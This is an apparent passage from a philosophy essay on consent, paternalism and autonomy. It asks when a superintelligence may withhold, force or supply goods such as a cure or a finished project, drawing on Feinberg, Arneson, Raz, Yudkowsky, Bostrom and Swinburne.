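In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) relies on the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which he translates as "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents". Because he defines harm as a setback that is also a wrong, someone who consents to a setback may not be harmed by it. A boxer may lose two teeth in a fight he agreed to, but his opponent hasn't violated his rights. Similarly, Ana's fall from 60 to 40 is a setback, but a superintelligence that withheld help because she asked it to has not wronged her.

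The consent has to be voluntary enough. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that a choice can fall short because of duress, a factual mistake, an unsuitable emotional state, bad reasoning or haste. The more serious and irreversible the danger, the more voluntary the choice must be. If someone is about to eat poison that he thinks is salt, we don't override his will by stopping him. Feinberg accepts this "soft" paternalism, but he rejects "hard" paternalism, which overrides even voluntary choices for a person's own good, as a reason for criminal laws. In his view, a rash person may risk his life because it "belongs to him and to no one else".

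Feinberg allows governments to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Arneson can't tell whether Feinberg would object to a private person who exaggerates the risks of smoking to save a friend's health. A superintelligence that treats people in their sleep isn't passing criminal laws either, so the objection to it has to come from Feinberg's broader ideal of personal sovereignty, which, according to Arneson, also limits what individuals may do to one another.

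### Arneson's case for paternalism

Arneson thinks Feinberg's position is indefensible. Part of his argument is that no right is plausibly absolute, because infringing a right sometimes does little damage to the interest it protects. If a man has fallen from a tall building and will hit the ground in two seconds, someone who shoots him on the way down infringes his right to life but takes almost nothing from him. Likewise, a seat-belt law frustrates people's interest in running their own lives much less than a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice. Arneson regards insisting on the right as "fanaticism" when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous.

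This is a strong argument for slipping Ana a single tablet that will raise her from 40 to 90, but a much weaker one for letting a superintelligence do the same whenever the balance looks similar. One correction might barely affect how much control Ana has over her life, but ten thousand would leave her with very little control, just as ten thousand trivial favours can use up a supplier's resources.

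Arneson also doubts that voluntary choice is as important as Feinberg's view requires. A lucky person can have a wonderful life without thinking carefully about anything, and an unlucky person can deliberate at every stage and still go from disaster to disaster. It is also odd to protect only careful choices if sovereignty is what matters, since we think nations have a right to base their domestic policies on delusions.

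Arneson also argues from fairness. Good choosers gain little from paternalism, because they would mostly have chosen well anyway, but bad choosers could gain a lot. Bad choosers also tend to have worse lives, often through no fault of their own. So Arneson suspects that opposition to paternalism is an ideology that favours people who are already doing well. Compared with a superintelligence, almost everyone is a bad chooser, so the argument would favour paternalism towards nearly the whole population. The main limit would be that a life ordered about by other people isn't a good life, which Arneson himself accepts.

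His best-known case is Tom, a competent and well-informed young man who wants to end his life because of a disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Feinberg has to accept that Tom has a right to do this. Arneson replies that people are trustees of their lives, with a duty to make something worthwhile of them, and that coercion may be justified when someone fails egregiously. That might apply to Ana if she refused the cure on a whim at 40, with decades of life at stake, but it wouldn't apply to a 90-year-old who declined to live to 95.

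None of these arguments depends on whether Ana is owed the cure. If Arneson is right, the good the treatment would do her can justify forcing it on her, and it would do her just as much good if she had no right to it. Her right gives her grounds to insist on the cure without giving anyone else a further reason to overrule her refusal.

### Ignorance, regret and pressure

Suppose Ana refuses because she has confused the cure with an older drug that causes brain damage. On Feinberg's view, such a mistake makes her refusal less than voluntary, so it doesn't release the superintelligence from its duty. The remedy is to correct her mistake and ask again. Treating her first is defensible only if she would die before anyone could explain.

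However, a valid refusal can't require too much understanding. Ana will probably never know how the tablet works. If that invalidated her refusal, it would also invalidate her acceptance, and nobody could agree to anything a superintelligence offered. It should be enough that she knows the treatment's likely effects and risks. She may also reasonably refuse a treatment because nobody can explain it to her.

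Arneson points out that factual errors can also affect what people want. Suppose Ana wants to bear her illness without medicine because she believes her grandmother did, when her grandmother secretly took tablets for years. If Ana knew this, she might want the cure. A superintelligence that knew it should presumably tell her. But it might know of a similar error behind almost everything people want, and it could choose which truths to mention to get the answer it preferred. A supplier could even escape its duties by talking people into waiving them this way. Such a waiver shouldn't count, even if everything the supplier said was true.

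Refusals can also affect a person's future self. Feinberg gives authority to the present self. Arneson illustrates this with young people who start smoking even though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. Their later regret doesn't make the choice less voluntary. By the same reasoning, Ana may refuse a cure that works only this year, even if she will wish at 60 that she had taken it.

The case is harder if she refuses help in advance and then asks for it. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which technology has solved almost every practical problem, and suggests that people who wanted real danger could enter zones where no help is available. *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a climber in such a zone who falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. The essay suggests that she might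 agree on a safe word beforehand, but leaves open whether the law should allow zones without one.

A patient who refuses treatment on Monday can usually ask for it on Tuesday, and the climber seems to be doing much the same. The superintelligence also loses nothing by rescuing her, so it has no complaint if she changes her mind. But she wanted a climb from which nobody could rescue her, and nobody can have one if the superintelligence always comes when someone shouts. Arneson interprets Feinberg as allowing past choices to bind people in this way. On the duty-based baseline, leaving her to die doesn't harm her if her earlier waiver still binds her, and harms her greatly if it doesn't, so we have to settle that first. Most of us would surely rescue her, because it would be strange to let her die out of respect for her authority over her own life while she was shouting for help.

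Suppose Ana wants the cure, but her religious community shuns anyone who takes it. Nobody threatens her with violence, and people may generally choose their own friends, so on Wertheimer's rights-based test the community isn't coercing her. On Raz's theory, though, she may have no real choice about refusing if taking the cure would mean losing her family, friends and work. Burra explains that Raz uses "personal needs" for whatever a person must have to continue the life she has embarked on, and that Raz thinks a life dictated by such needs isn't autonomous.

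But if the pressure invalidates her waiver, it doesn't follow that the superintelligence may treat her by force, which would leave her healthy but shunned. It still owes her an offer she can actually accept. It might ask her in private, provide a treatment nobody would notice, or help her start again somewhere else. If she still refuses after that, it becomes much more plausible that this is what she wants.

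### Control over one's own life as an entitlement

People may be owed some control over their lives even when nobody has asked for their consent, although so far we have assumed that they mostly need protection against treatment they have refused. Suppose Ruth has spent six years building a wooden boat in her shed. Her well-being is at 70 while she works on it and would be at 85 if she finished it. One night, the superintelligence finishes the boat for her, more skilfully than she ever could, and her well-being rises to 75. She is better off than she was the day before, but if the superintelligence owed it to her to leave the boat alone, it has harmed her by 10.

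Raz's ideal of autonomy helps explain why it might owe her this. Burra distinguishes two things Raz means by autonomy, the capacity to shape one's life and the achievement of having shaped it. Raz thinks the capacity is valuable only because using it is, so it isn't enough that Ruth could have built a boat. How her life came about matters as well as what it contains. If the superintelligence chose Ruth's career, friends and hobbies, and all of them suited her perfectly, she might be very happy, but she would have done little to shape her life.

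Supplying everything could also leave people with too few worthwhile options, even if nobody stopped them from doing anything. If a superintelligence designed every building, someone could still draw houses as a hobby, but people might no longer recognize her as an architect. That doesn't show that anyone owed her the profession, just as blacksmiths had no claim against the makers of cars. Raz's test is whether an adequate range of options remains. Losing architecture alone would hardly make the range inadequate, but losing every activity in which people depend on one another's work might.

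Raz's theory helps Ana less if she wants to refuse the cure, because being well would give her more options and Raz allows some paternalism for the sake of autonomy. He does think coercion can insult a person by treating her as someone who can't run her own life, even when it has little effect on her options. That insult is perhaps what is wrong with curing Ana in her sleep, but it has to be weighed against many years of better health.

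If step (2) were true, and agents owed people whatever they could easily supply, the superintelligence would owe it to Ruth not to finish her boat. Leaving the boat alone takes almost no effort, and it makes her better off than finishing it would. This is a problem for the argument from cheap provision, which treats withholding as the danger. By the argument's own standard, an agent that handed over everything it could make might fall well short of what it owed people. To meet that standard, an agent would have to work out, for each person and each good, whether the person would be better off with it or without it.

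### When help replaces a person's own efforts

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky identifies two dangers of very strong help. It can be so strong that outcomes no longer depend on a person's own choices, and so reliable that people stop using their own strength. His example of the second is that some children whose parents leave them a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never find a reason to do much. A superintelligence couldn't solve the problem by pretending that it wouldn't help, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

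Suppose a superintelligence wants you to have at least $1,000,000 this year. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250 and otherwise leaves you alone. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, you made no difference to the total, because if you had been going to earn nothing, the superintelligence would have predicted that and given you the full million.

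These views differ over what to hold fixed. If we hold the $250 fixed, each dollar you earn is a dollar more. If instead we hold the superintelligence's policy fixed, and its predictions are perfect, then someone who earns *e* dollars ends up with

max(1,000,000, *e*),

so nothing you earn below a million makes any difference to the total. Now suppose it gives everyone a million dollars regardless. You end up with *e* + 1,000,000, which is $1,999,750 in this case. The second policy helps you far more but leaves every dollar of your earnings counting. Yudkowsky has the defender of the second view accept this consequence, that a much larger gift can interfere less with a person's life.

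A comment below *Free to Optimize* suggests that we care about what a superintelligence would have done if we had worked more or less hard. That seems right, and it is less mysterious than saying that we care about how a superintelligence thinks when all we receive is money. The concern isn't peculiar to superintelligences. People on means-tested benefits have the same complaint when the state takes away a pound for every pound they earn. The counterfactual baseline doesn't capture this complaint if we compare the $250 with no gift, since you are then $250 better off.

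Yudkowsky tentatively proposes that the superintelligence improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He compares them to gravity. People know that gravity works the same way for everyone, so they don't pray to it to spare an aeroplane. They learn how it works and build better aeroplanes. For Ana, such a rule might be that any pharmacy will give the tablet to anyone with her illness who asks for it. She could plan around this rule much more easily than around an agent that decides each day what would be best for her.

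In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels run by vast artificial intelligences called Minds, which supply whatever people ask for. Its citizens are healthy and mostly happy, but they worry about being useless. Yudkowsky compares them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who fight the White Witch alongside Aslan, a lion who could have defeated her without them. He thinks that people like us need to make our own destiny without the Minds taking part, and that jobs a Mind invents to keep people busy would not be enough.

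Yudkowsky rejects the idea that illnesses like Ana's should remain so that human doctors have something to do. He thinks that when people need rescuing, we should rescue them as fast as possible. He also denies that preventing suffering can give life a lasting meaning, because we would eventually run out of victims.

His complaint against the Minds is also weaker than Ruth's complaint about her boat, because the superintelligence interfered with something she was doing. A Mind can overshadow people just by being better at everything, and we don't normally think that a chess champion wrongs the previous one by beating him. Some people might also want the Minds around. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* replied that human societies need something like them as protection against would-be conquerors. Yudkowsky treats the question as partly about what existing people would prefer. If it is, it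 seems wrong for one person to decide for everyone, whether for or against having Minds.

### What remains to do in a solved world

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* extends this to a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort has no practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work alone shallow redundancy. Redundancy becomes deep when even self-improvement is pointless. For example, machines might keep our bodies fit while we slept and edit our brains, so that nobody needed to exercise or study.

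Bostrom is fairly optimistic about such lives. He thinks they could contain extraordinary beauty and pleasure, and that a superintelligence could give people tasks that used all their abilities, which he calls artificial purpose. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must aim at the good and actually produce value, which people could no longer do if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning, so we can't tell whether the pleasure would make up for the loss.

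Even adequate compensation may not give people everything they are owed. The duty-based baseline uses a single level of welfare, so enough bliss could bring Ruth back to 85 after she lost her boat. But a shop that owes a customer a violin can't meet that duty by delivering a more valuable piano, unless the customer accepts it. If Ruth has a claim to control her own projects, bliss can make her better off without satisfying that claim.

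Some goods would survive because machines can't supply them. *Book Review* points out that people can already reach high places by helicopter, but mountaineers don't count that as climbing. A woman may also want to honour her grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her, and no machine can do that for her. Other suggestions are less convincing. Bostrom imagines one person making herself sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. *Book Review* finds this gimmicky, and also doubts that sports would stay exciting if a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would ever lift.

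### Three ways to supply a good

A superintelligence could deliver goods unconditionally, supply them when people ask, or supply the means and leave the results to them. These arrangements suit Ana and Ruth differently:

| Way of supplying | Ana, whose illness is curable | Ruth, who wants to build her own boat |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional delivery | 90, even if she has refused | 75, with a boat she didn't finish |
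| Supply on request | 90 if she asks, 40 if she refuses | 85 if she never asks for the finished boat |
| Means without results | 90 if a hospital can make the tablets, otherwise 40 | 85, perhaps sooner with good timber and tools |

Unconditional delivery is best for someone who can't ask, such as an unconscious patient who has never refused treatment. In other cases, it ignores Ana's power to waive her claim and Ruth's wish to finish the boat. Any figure for how well off Ana is after forced treatment must also account for whatever she loses by not deciding for herself.

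Supply on request respects both of them, but people who don't know that a cure exists won't ask for it, so the superintelligence should tell Ana what is available. Ruth, however, could ask at any time, and after a bad week in the shed she might give in and regret it. The Culture also supplies goods on request, and Yudkowsky thinks this makes its people weak. Ruth could ask the superintelligence to refuse any request for a finished boat until the spring. Nobody is in danger, so holding her to her word seems much more acceptable than leaving the climber in the crevasse.

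Supplying means without results is the best arrangement for Ruth. Ana wants to be well and doesn't care who cures her, so this arrangement also works for her if the superintelligence gives hospitals the formula and they can make the tablets. If no hospital can make them, giving Ana a chemistry textbook instead would be unacceptable, because it would leave her sick.

Someone who values control over their own life should want a superintelligence to take their requests as seriously as their refusals. This counts against a rule that, outside medicine, it should supply only means. Suppose a man asks for a finished boat because he likes sailing and hates carpentry. If the superintelligence tells him to build one himself because the effort would do him good, it is being paternalistic. It might be right about the effort, and it may owe him no boat, but it can't claim to be respecting his control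 over his own life.

### Swinburne on suffering and responsibility

Murphy argued that a perfect being is not required to promote its creatures' welfare. Richard Swinburne gives a different reason why a good God might not prevent suffering. In *Is There a God?* (1996), he argues that it is good for people to have real responsibility for one another, and that they can't have it unless they are able to do serious harm or leave others in serious trouble. He compares a God who always intervened to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but watches every move and steps in at the first mistake, so that the elder son isn't really in charge of anything.

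The same argument could apply to a superintelligence that withheld Ana's cure so that her doctors would have to find one and her brother would have to look after her. They would have important work to do, and what happened to her would depend on them. This is a more serious responsibility than Bostrom's artificial purpose offers, because Ana really would be ill.

The objection is that Ana suffers for it and never agreed to. Swinburne replies partly that being of use to others is a good for the person who suffers, even if she didn't choose it. That may comfort someone who can't be cured, but few of us would accept it from a doctor who had the tablets to cure us. He also argues that God has rights over us that strangers lack. A parent may let a younger son suffer somewhat for his brother's benefit, because the parent is partly responsible for the boy's existence, and God is much more responsible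 for ours. Swinburne thinks this right has limits, since God must give each person a life that is good on balance.

Even if this defence works for God, it doesn't extend to a superintelligence, which didn't create Ana and so has at most a stranger's rights over her. A defender of Swinburne can add that God couldn't have consulted people before they existed, but the superintelligence can ask Ana today. She might agree to wait a month while the hospital tries its own treatment, as patients sometimes let a student take their blood although a nurse would do it better. She could also change her mind, just as the patient can ask for the nurse if the student misses the vein twice.
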